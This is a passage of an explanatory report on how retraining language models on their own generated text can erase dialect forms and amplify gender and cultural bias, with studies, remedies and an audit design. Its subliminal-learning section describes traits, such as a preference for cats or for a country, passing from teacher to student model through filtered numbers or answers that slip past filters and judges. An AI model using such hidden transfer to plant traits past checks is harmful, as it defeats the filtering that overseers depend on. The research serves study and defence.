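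The paper reports no experiments, and Zaghouani says it can't estimate the size of the risk for any model or dialect. The Arabic audits don't provide an estimate either, because they measured models at a single point in time and didn't retrain them on their own answers. They show that models often start with a strong preference for the standard variety, but not whether retraining strengthens it.

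As with the male engineers in the toy model, the preference for *sawfa* would grow if it was already the more likely choice and developers sampled at a low temperature, or if a filter or judge favored the standard form.

Models can favour a variety other than the standard one. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) compared models' accuracy on exam questions in two varieties of Egyptian Arabic that differ in prestige. Nearly all did better in the more prestigious variety, though often by a small margin. Even a corpus with no text in the standard variety could therefore replace a regional dialect with a more prestigious one.

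### How rare forms vanish

Chance can remove a dialect's rare forms even if nothing favours the standard. Suppose a model uses a certain form once in every 1,000 sentences. The probability that a batch of 1,000 independent sentences doesn't contain it is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

If a dialect has 1,000 forms this rare, about 370 of them will be missing from the batch. A model retrained to copy the batch exactly would never use those forms again unless it was later trained on outside data that contained them.

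A form that survives the first round faces the same risk in the next. After five rounds, the chance that the model has lost it is about 73%, and after ten it is about 84%. Larger batches greatly reduce the risk. With 10,000 sentences, the chance of losing the form in the first round is about 1 in 22,000.

A low temperature removes much of that protection. If the model is choosing between the rare form and one standard equivalent, a temperature of 0.7 cuts the rare form's frequency from once in 1,000 sentences to about once in 19,000. A batch of 1,000 sentences then has a 95% chance of containing no instance of the rare form.

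Real models don't forget forms this completely. Continued training may leave a small probability for a form that was missing from the latest batch, and restarted training restores what the early model had learned about it. But real sentences aren't independent, so if a word appears several times in one story and nowhere else, a batch can miss it more easily than the calculation suggests.

Frequency may also not be what mainly determines which forms disappear. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, tracked 17 features of English through eleven generations of text from five small models. In each round, a model wrote 3,000 texts and then trained further on them. In GPT-2, connecting words such as "however" became 126% more common, and hedges such as "perhaps" rose by 44%. Question marks fell by 92%, passives by 56% and subjunctives by 53%.

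Liu proposes that a structure is more likely to decline if it needs several linked grammatical choices. A passive, for example, needs the right auxiliary and verb form together, whereas "perhaps" can go almost anywhere. Across the five models, this structural depth correlated at 0.54 with the rate of decline, compared with 0.23 for rarity. In a control where GPT-2 trained on new human text each round, the features barely changed, and their changes had almost no link to depth.

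The pattern was less consistent in the other models. In one with 1.4 billion parameters, passives fell by half, but question marks became 44% more common. Even in GPT-2, the link with depth wasn't statistically significant, and it was weak in three shorter reruns.

The experiment concerns English grammar and is only indirect evidence about dialects, but it suggests that counting rare words could miss some of the loss. Tunisian speakers negate with a two-part form, *ma...sh*, where Standard Arabic uses a single word such as *lam*. Under Liu's theory, the two-part form might be more fragile, but nobody has tested this. Broad measures of complexity would be poor warnings of such loss, because in GPT-2 average word length and variety of vocabulary both rose while passives and questions declined.

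### Filters that penalise dialect

Developers can also remove text in a dialect before training starts. The best evidence comes from African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined C4, an English web collection whose developers dropped every page containing a word on a block list. This filter removed about 8% of all documents, but 37% of those a classifier had identified as African American Language.

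The block list also changed which features of the dialect were common. Sentences without a form of "be", such as "he running", were the most common feature before filtering but much rarer afterwards. A model trained on the filtered collection would learn from a smaller, distorted sample of the dialect.

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality on other web text. On average, 13 of them were more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream white English. A weakness of the test is that it relied on a classifier to sort the texts into the two groups. The team kept only texts that the classifier rated at least 80% likely to belong to their group, but among C4 texts rated that highly for African American Language, native speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than a third. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers'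 names, which a good quality filter should reject, so some of the apparent bias against the dialect may come from filters removing junk. Still, Zaghouani cites separate research in which hate-speech detectors disproportionately flagged dialect features as toxic.

Some text that survives filtering also represents the dialect poorly. Annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found dialect features were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and that most of those weren't written by a person. Some were advertisements from companies imitating Black slang.

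In Arabic, developers sometimes exclude dialects on purpose. *AQL-Lite* (2026), which continued the pretraining of Arabic models, adopted a "100% MSA" (Modern Standard Arabic) policy. Its classifier kept 275 billion of 325 billion tokens and labelled the rest as dialect. The developers plan to try controlled mixtures of MSA and dialect later.

A quality score can have a similar effect without any such policy. Jon and colleagues found that COMET, a common automatic measure of translation quality, usually scored standard translations higher than dialect ones, even with a human dialect translation for comparison. A developer who kept only the translations with the best COMET scores would be selecting for the standard in every round, which could turn a default into prestige drift.

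### Testing with the words used for training

Automatic dialect checks can be wrong in either direction. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), a language identifier scored models at zero accuracy on Gulf Arabic, even when the text was clearly colloquial and plausible for the region, partly because its dialect labels didn't match the countries in the test.

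A Korean experiment shows how a check on synthetic text can exaggerate its success. In *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, Han (2026) tested how well synthetic text could replace real dialect conversations, which developers can't share under the licence. Han trained copies of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on real or synthetic examples from five regions. For the synthetic examples, a model wrote sentences in standard Korean, and a program replaced words and endings with dialect forms collected from real conversations.

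Han measured what share of the benefit of real data the synthetic data recovered:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{score with synthetic data} - \text{score before training}}{\text{score with real data} - \text{score before training}}.$$

The best synthetic version used 26,600 examples, compared with 8,600 real ones. It recovered 63.7% of the real data's benefit for understanding dialect and 91.2% for identifying the region. For writing dialect, recovery was 72.4% when Han compared the output with human dialect sentences, but 119.3% on a test that counted words typical of the requested region, which would mean the synthetic data helped more than the real data.

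The difference came from the word list. Every dialect form that the test rewarded was one the program could insert into the training text, so the model could score well by repeating those forms, whether or not it had learned the rest of the dialect.

To check this, Han set aside a fifth of the word list before generating new training text. The program couldn't insert those words, and the test counted only them. With 8,600 synthetic examples in each case, the recovery figures were:

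| Measure | Program could insert the test words (%) | Program could not insert them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding dialect | 64.2 | 67.6 |
| Identifying the region | 71.3 | 73.3 |
| Writing, compared with human sentences | 67.9 | 70.2 |
| Writing, dialect words used | 91.8 | 8.1 |
| Writing, words from the right region | 101.9 | 25.6 |

The model had learned very few dialect words beyond those in its training text, though it was no worse at understanding dialect or at writing sentences close to the human ones. If a synthetic corpus leaves out a regional word, a model trained on it probably won't produce that word, and a test built from the same list won't show that it is missing.

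The comparison with human sentences is also imperfect because it penalises a correct dialect phrase that differs from the one the human used. Han ran no human evaluation, and the main comparison uses only one training run for each version. The experiment covers a single round, with rules supplying the dialect, so it shows how an audit can mislead but not whether self-training makes a dialect fade.

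### When speakers disagree

Asking speakers would avoid the problem with word lists, but speakers may disagree. In Li and de Wynter (2026), *The Hrunting of AI*, three native speakers of each of five varieties judged model-written answers for dialect, accuracy and completeness. An agreement score of 1 is perfect. The last column gives the results for Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the four models overall.

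| Variety | Agreement between speakers | Answers rated good (%) |
|---|---|---|
| African American Language | 0.98 | 96.4 |
| Yorkshire English | 0.96 | 97.6 |
| Geordie (north-east England) | 0.67 | 71.0 |
| West Frisian (Netherlands) | 0.61 | 39.0 |
| Cornish English | 0.51 | 58.3 |

Some of the bad answers were in the wrong language or dialect, though not always in the standard dialect. When asked for Cornish English, models sometimes wrote in Cornish, a separate Celtic language, and the speakers left 212 comments about this. They left 216 comments about answers in Dutch instead of West Frisian.

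Li and de Wynter next trained a small Qwen model to judge the answers, as a developer might do to filter synthetic text. Training on the speakers' judgements raised its accuracy in Cornish English from 55.2% to 70.0%. Adding synthetic examples that another model had written and labelled reduced accuracy by 9.4 points, and preference training with DPO reduced it by 17.3. They conclude that low agreement between speakers makes both methods ineffective and sometimes harmful.

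The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. Synthetic examples helped in Yorkshire English, where agreement was high, but they also helped in West Frisian, where it was nearly as low as in Cornish English. The team tried preference training only in Cornish English, so there is no high-agreement dialect for comparison. Cornish English also has relatively few speakers, and the models had probably seen little of it, which could explain the poor results even if disagreement had no effect. Disagreements are also not always mistakes, since two speakers from different parts of Cornwall could reasonably judge the same word differently. A filter that kept only the answers they agreed on could remove the local variation that the corpus was meant to preserve.

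## Whether filtering, rebalancing and audits break the loop

The simplest way to stop a model from learning its own errors is to remove them before it trains. Developers need a word list, a classifier or a reviewer to recognise these errors, and low-resource languages are short of all three. For instance, when Reaj and colleagues used a classifier trained on Chinese text to flag Bengali comments, most of the flagged comments they checked were harmless.

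Even good tools can't filter out a stereotype that shows up only across many texts. If 700 of 1,000 generated stories about engineers are about men, a developer who wants equal numbers has to rebalance the set, either by discarding 400 stories about men or by generating 400 more about women. Discarding stories is wasteful in a language with little text. The extra stories would come from the same model, which may give its female engineers stereotyped personalities.

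Kattamuri and colleagues tried filtering and gender-swapping on English prompts. Swapping seemed to work better, while filtering had mixed results. They suspect that the filter also removed valid text and left the rest less varied.

### Selecting examples in four African languages

Developers often keep the generated examples that score best on some measure of quality, assuming that a model will learn more from them. *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) tested that assumption in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. Each language had two tasks, sorting news by topic and sorting texts by sentiment, which gave eight combinations.

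For each combination, the researchers took 64 real labelled examples and had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model write up to three times as many new ones. Five selection methods then each chose 64 examples from the same pool. The researchers trained a small classifier on the real examples plus each method's selection, so only the chosen examples differed between methods.

The audit relied partly on counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of a text that differ only in the feature that should decide the label. Given a positive Hausa sentence, the generator wrote a negative version in the same style, with the other content unchanged. A second classifier then labeled the new version. If it did not choose "negative", the original example might not teach the difference between positive and negative. The audit also checked for text copied from the test data and for labels that a program could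 guess from superficial features such as length. A larger Qwen model judged whether each label was correct.

| Selection method | Labels judged correct (%) | Kept examples that fail a check (%) | Classifier score (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 64 generated | 76.7 | 48.6 | 0.167 |
| Highest judged quality | 89.0 | 24.6 | 0.202 |
| Mix of quality, complexity and variety | 86.9 | 29.9 | 0.128 |
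| Remove failures, then choose at random | 83.6 | 10.9 | 0.133 |
| Remove failures, then rank by audit scores | 90.4 | 16.2 | 0.163 |

The method with the most correct labels produced a slightly worse classifier than taking the first 64 examples without checking them. Within the eight combinations, the correlation between judged correctness and the classifier's score averaged 0.04, which is practically no relationship.

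All the classifiers performed poorly, however, which limits what the comparison can show. In three of the eight combinations, nearly every method got the same score because the classifier had collapsed. In the other five, the correlation rose to 0.50, so the audit may have had some predictive value where the classifier learned anything. Even in those five, choosing by judged quality scored 0.226, compared with 0.163 for the best-audited set. Ha Xuan and colleagues used only one random seed, and their margins of error are too wide to show that any method beats no selection. The results give reason to distrust audit scores as a substitute for testing the trained model, but they are weak evidence for preferring one method over another.

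Only 33.4% of the Amharic pairs passed the counterfactual check, compared with 53% to 59% in the other languages. In the two Amharic tests, 61% and 41% of the examples kept by the best-audited method still failed a check, presumably because too few passed to reach the 64 it needed. The classifier used for checking may be part of the problem. The team trained it on the same 64 real examples, and a classifier trained on those alone averaged only 0.087 in the five informative combinations. A check like this needs a fair amount of human data to be reliable, and languages with that much data have less need for synthetic text.

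All the audit scores were automatic, and no speaker of the four languages reviewed the text. A label counted as correct if one Qwen model agreed with another, but both models could easily make the same mistake. Ha Xuan and colleagues also measured usefulness, not social bias. Training data chosen for fairness might produce a fairer model that is worse at its task, so developers would have to test both fairness and task performance.

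### What biased text does to the next model

The most detailed study of bias inheritance is *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, which Miaomiao Li, Hao Chen and colleagues presented at the ACL computational linguistics conference in 2026. In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 generated biased text, and the team fine-tuned the same model on mixtures of human-written examples and 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% generated text.

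The team defined six types of bias by how the prompt introduced people. Each prompt either describes one person (contextual) or describes two and makes the model choose between them (contrastive). It also either states traits (explicit) or gives only names (implicit). The team divided explicit prompts further by whether they mention one trait (single) or combine several (intersectional). They didn't divide implicit prompts this way because a name can suggest both gender and culture.

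| Type of bias | Example of a biography the model had to write |
|---|---|
| Contextual, single, explicit | A female professor |
| Contextual, intersectional, explicit | A 40-year-old man influenced by Portuguese culture |
| Contextual, implicit | A person called João |
| Contrastive, single, explicit | The better of two professors, a man and a woman |
| Contrastive, intersectional, explicit | The better of two engineers who differ in age, gender and culture |
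| Contrastive, implicit | The better of two colleagues called María and Wei |

A seventh, neutral prompt was only a request for a biography of, say, a professor. The team counted everything the model wrote from these prompts as biased, without scoring each text. It also had no unbiased generated text for comparison, so some of the effects may come from training on model-written text in general.

Li, Chen and colleagues tested the resulting models on ten tasks. Three concerned gender: guessing a profession from a biography, recommending a salary and choosing whom to hire. The other seven concerned culture. In six, the model had to detect offensive language, hate speech, spam, vulgarity, bias or abuse in Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese or Spanish text. In the seventh, it wrote stories about characters with names from those cultures.

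Generated text raised the recommended salaries of both sexes, but it raised men's more for every type except contrastive implicit. In the profession task, accuracy rose for men and fell for women. The team describes this as a wider gap, but the paper's charts show accuracy of roughly 80% to 82% for men and 85% to 87% for women, so the gap narrowed. The fall in accuracy for women is still a harm, but an auditor who looked only at the gap would have recorded an improvement.

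In the hiring task, the model chose among eight equally qualified candidates who differed only in name. After training, it picked Spanish men more often and, for almost every type of bias, picked Arab candidates less often. In the stories, the share of negative adjectives rose for Arabic names when generated text made up 20% or 50% of the training data, but fell for Spanish names.

With 10% or 20% generated text, models generally got better at detection tasks such as spotting spam and hate speech, but they got worse at detecting bias and abuse, even when the share of generated text was small. A filter that sharply cuts the amount of biased text may therefore leave some harm even as scores on a general benchmark improve.

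Rebalancing the number of men and women in generated text may not be enough to remove gender bias. Given neutral prompts, which gave no instruction about gender, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in every profession except architect, including software engineering. Yet after training on text from such prompts, it still favoured men on salary, the opposite of what someone counting men and women in the text would have predicted.

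The team also ran five rounds with neutral prompts, training each on an equal mix of human-written and generated biographies. Recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, though only by a few thousand dollars on figures above $100,000. Accuracy at guessing professions dropped for both. The team reports no control trained for five rounds on human text alone, so this isn't clear evidence of amplification in the strict sense. It does suggest that using half human data in each round may not be enough to stop a gap from widening.

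The direction of the bias also varied between models. After the team fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 89,600 biographies, half of them generated, the model moved towards women in both salary and hiring, although it already chose women for most jobs. Four Qwen3 models moved towards men, and the salary gap generally widened with model size. A DeepSeek model moved towards women. A developer who always added stories about women would therefore reduce the skew in some models and increase it in others.

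### Warnings, masks and a changed training objective

Li, Chen and colleagues tried three remedies during training. In the token method, they put a warning before each generated text saying that it might contain bias, in the hope that the model would treat it with caution. In the mask method, they replaced names and cultural labels such as "Arabic" with a placeholder, and gendered pronouns with neutral ones. The loss method changes what the model is trained to minimise. It adds a penalty for the distance between the average internal representations of human and generated text:

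$$L_{\text{align}} = \lVert \bar{\phi}_{\text{human}} - \bar{\phi}_{\text{generated}} \rVert^2,$$

where $\phi$ is the list of numbers with which the model represents a text, and the bar means an average over the whole set.

Warnings worked best for guessing professions from biographies. They helped less with culture, which is harder for a model to recognise as a source of bias, and only modestly with hiring, at the 5% share. In one case, where 5% of the text compared a man with a woman, the team thinks the warning may have strengthened the bias by drawing the model's attention to the contrast.

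Masking was the weakest method overall. It helped somewhat when there was little generated text and the bias lay in explicit labels, but it can't remove a stereotype expressed in the rest of the story. If a model has learned to describe women as caring and men as ambitious, changing "she" to "they" leaves those descriptions in place.

The loss method worked best on hiring and salaries. It worked less well when half the data was generated, and for two types of bias the model remained slightly worse than with no generated text. It also had little effect when generated and human text already had similar representations, as with some of the cultural questions. Matching averages is imprecise because two collections of text can have the same average and still portray women differently.

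The improvements were mostly small. In cultural classification, the average results with and without the remedies were all within about one point of each other. The p-values for the three methods were 0.036, 0.049 and 0.022. These are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but they aren't strong evidence given so many combinations of task, bias and share. On GPT-4o-mini, masking raised the share of men among those hired but left a gap between men and women.

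These methods would be harder to use in Hausa or Odia. A warning helps only if the model can recognise bias in the language. Masking needs lists of names, group labels and gendered words, and Bengali has no gendered pronouns to replace. In Amharic, replacing the pronouns would leave other grammatical signs of gender. The loss method needs human text of the same kind. If that text is full of stereotypes, the penalty pulls the model towards them.

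### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Filters and masks can only remove a bias that is visible somewhere in the text. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from text that never mentions it, an effect called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often answers "cat".

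The effect is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, meaning that both started from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a geometric explanation. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_T = \theta_0 + \varepsilon u$ the weights of the biased teacher, where $u$ is a direction of length 1 and $\varepsilon$ is how far the teacher has moved. If training on the numbers moves the student by $\delta$, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

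$$\lVert \theta_0 + \delta - \theta_T \rVert^2 - \lVert \theta_0 - \theta_T \rVert^2 = \lVert \delta \rVert^2 - 2\varepsilon\,\delta^{\top}u.$$

If $\delta$ is small and points partly along $u$, the result is negative, so the student moves closer to the teacher. Such a $\delta$ is plausible because the shift in the teacher's weights also slightly changed the numbers it wrote, and a student that learns to reproduce those numbers may shift in the same way. A model with a different base has differently arranged weights, so training on the same numbers needn't push it towards cats.

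Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of a small set of added weights (LoRA). It also depended on the opening instructions. One student was trained with instructions that called it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about animals when tested with those instructions, but in 0.9% when tested with Qwen's own instructions.

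Feng and colleagues dispute the claim about LoRA. When they trained a student on 25,800 lists of numbers, it named cats 87% of the time with the smallest possible LoRA addition and 3% of the time with all the weights trained. But with 500,000 different lists, training all the weights also passed on the preference strongly. Repeating a small set many times had a much weaker effect. A developer who generates a large synthetic corpus would be closer to the 500,000-list case.

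A variant called phantom transfer is closer to ordinary filtering. The teacher answers everyday instructions, and researchers use rules and a model judge to remove every answer that refers to, say, the United Kingdom. A student trained on the remaining answers can still acquire the teacher's bias in favor of the country. But according to Feng and colleagues, later work found that people and model judges could often spot subtle traces in those answers, so a better filter might catch some of them. A bias can also pass through selection alone, when a biased model's scores determine which existing pairs of answers go into preference training. A model that filters human-written text could therefore pass its bias to a model trained on that text.

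Self-training always meets the condition that teacher and student share a base model, because the student is either the same model as the teacher or its direct successor. Removing every sentence that contains an insult or a stereotyped nurse may therefore not stop the bias from passing to the next round. If training restarts from an early model, text generated by a later model could pass on a bias that the early model lacked.

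However, the formula suggests that this effect is limited in continued training. The student starts with the teacher's exact weights, so $\varepsilon$ is zero and the student is already as biased as the teacher. Subliminal learning could help a bias survive filtering, but it doesn't explain why the bias would grow beyond the teacher's level. Most experiments also used simple preferences, such as a favourite animal or religion, and a gender stereotype learned from billions of sentences may behave differently.

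### Restarting, and keeping human text in every round

Restarting each round from an early model countered most of the traits that Roe and colleagues had implanted, but not the gender gap in the biography experiment.

Restarting from an early model also requires that the model be good enough to return to. A team working on Odia may depend on an open model from a large company, and each new release may have been trained on more machine-written Odia than the last. The team could keep starting from an older release, but would then give up whatever the newer one had learned.

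To remedy repetition, *Data Feedback Loops* trains a model until it nearly memorises its data. This made the model far worse at predicting unseen text, raising its perplexity from 32 to 599.

Including human text in every training round is the remedy with the best theoretical support, although it limits drift more reliably than it removes a skew. Zaghouani suggests capping synthetic text at about 20% of a dialect collection, but he offers the number as an example and does not base it on an experiment. In the toy model of male engineers, with 20% synthetic text and a temperature of 0.7, the share of men would settle at about 72% instead of rising towards 100%.

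For the smallest languages, the cap would rule out most synthetic text. A developer with the 688 human-written examples in Chichewa could add only 172 generated ones, whereas translations made up about 94% of the BYOL project's set. The reweighting method that Wang, Cai and colleagues tested is limited by the same shortage of human text.

### Native reviewers and labelled provenance

Under Zaghouani's guidelines for dialect collections, native speakers and language experts would check everything a model helped to produce for spelling, meaning, tone and cultural acceptability before release. They would record their disagreements as possible evidence of variation within the dialect instead of forcing a single answer.

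This kind of review is slow and requires suitable reviewers. A language with a few thousand speakers may have no one with the time to read ten thousand generated stories, and reviewers from one town may reject correct forms from another. The guidelines call for reviewers from different regions and backgrounds. If time is limited, it would make sense to focus on texts about groups that are often insulted and texts that will be used in several rounds of training.

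Labelled provenance means each text comes with a record of its origin. Zaghouani recommends noting whether a text is synthetic, which model wrote it, when, and from what prompt. Human and synthetic texts would go into separate parts of the collection. A developer could then leave out everything an earlier version of the same model wrote, or work out how much human text a training round contains. Without labels, nobody can do this reliably, since automatic detectors miss much of the machine-written text in languages other than English.

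Labels are useful only if they stay attached to the text. Someone who copies a labelled story to a website will probably leave out the label, and a later crawl will collect the story as if a person had written it. Labels therefore work best inside a project that controls its own data, and do little about text that is already online.

The guidelines also recommend grounding generated text in real examples of the dialect. Before drafting a dictionary entry, for example, the model would retrieve sentences written by speakers, and the team would check that those sentences contain the forms used in the draft. If there are too few examples, the draft goes to an expert. To catch gradual drift, the team would count selected dialect words in each release and compare the counts with those in a baseline version. Comparing each release only with the previous one could miss a slow change, because each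 step would seem too small to matter.

Zaghouani tested none of these measures. They are sensible precautions, but how much they would reduce bias or prestige drift is unknown.

### An audit that could detect amplification

Checking the training text alone can't establish whether a loop strengthens a bias, because the same text can affect a model strongly or hardly at all depending on how developers train on it. An audit has to follow the model itself through several rounds. Proskurina and colleagues did much of this in their experiment with biographies, using a small model, about two million tokens per round and a single Nvidia H100 processor. At that scale, a university team could probably afford a similar experiment in Hausa or Odia.

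The team should give the model the same test after every round. Speakers should write the items, because translated ones may contain stereotypes that mean little locally. By Kumar's estimate for translated tests, the team would need about 850 items to detect a small shift reliably. The items must stay out of the training data. The Korean dialect experiment showed that any word list used to test the model should differ from the one used to prepare the text. The test should use the same opening instructions as users' requests, because those instructions mattered a lot in the wolf experiment.

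A second copy of the model should train for the same number of rounds on the same amount of human text. If $b_t$ is the measured bias after round $t$, the amplification is

$$A_t = (b_t^{\text{loop}} - b_0^{\text{loop}}) - (b_t^{\text{human}} - b_0^{\text{human}}).$$

In the seeded continued version of the biography experiment, $A_t$ is 3.3, 4.1, 3.5 and 7.8 points for the first four rounds. Calculating it for every round makes it easier to tell a one-time shift from a bias that keeps growing.

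Ideally, the control would get new human text in each round. Five rounds at the scale of the biography experiment, plus the initial training, would take about 12 million tokens. That is much less than Katz and colleagues collected for Yiddish, but more than some languages have in digital form. A team with less text could reuse it, as Proskurina and colleagues did, and accept a weaker comparison.

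The whole experiment should then be run several times with different random seeds, because a single run can be a fluke, as many were for Roe and colleagues. If final bias scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across repeated runs, a team would need about five loops and five controls for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 17 of each. The team should use this measured variation to set its threshold before looking at the results. For a stereotype that is already strong, the threshold should be well below the 15 points that Roe and colleagues used.

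The audit should measure how the model describes invented people and how it treats real ones, because either can get worse without the other. It should also include standard tests of ability, because a general decline in ability can look like fairness. Native speakers should check samples from every round for insults and the wrong dialect, without knowing which round each sample came from or whether the loop or the control produced it.
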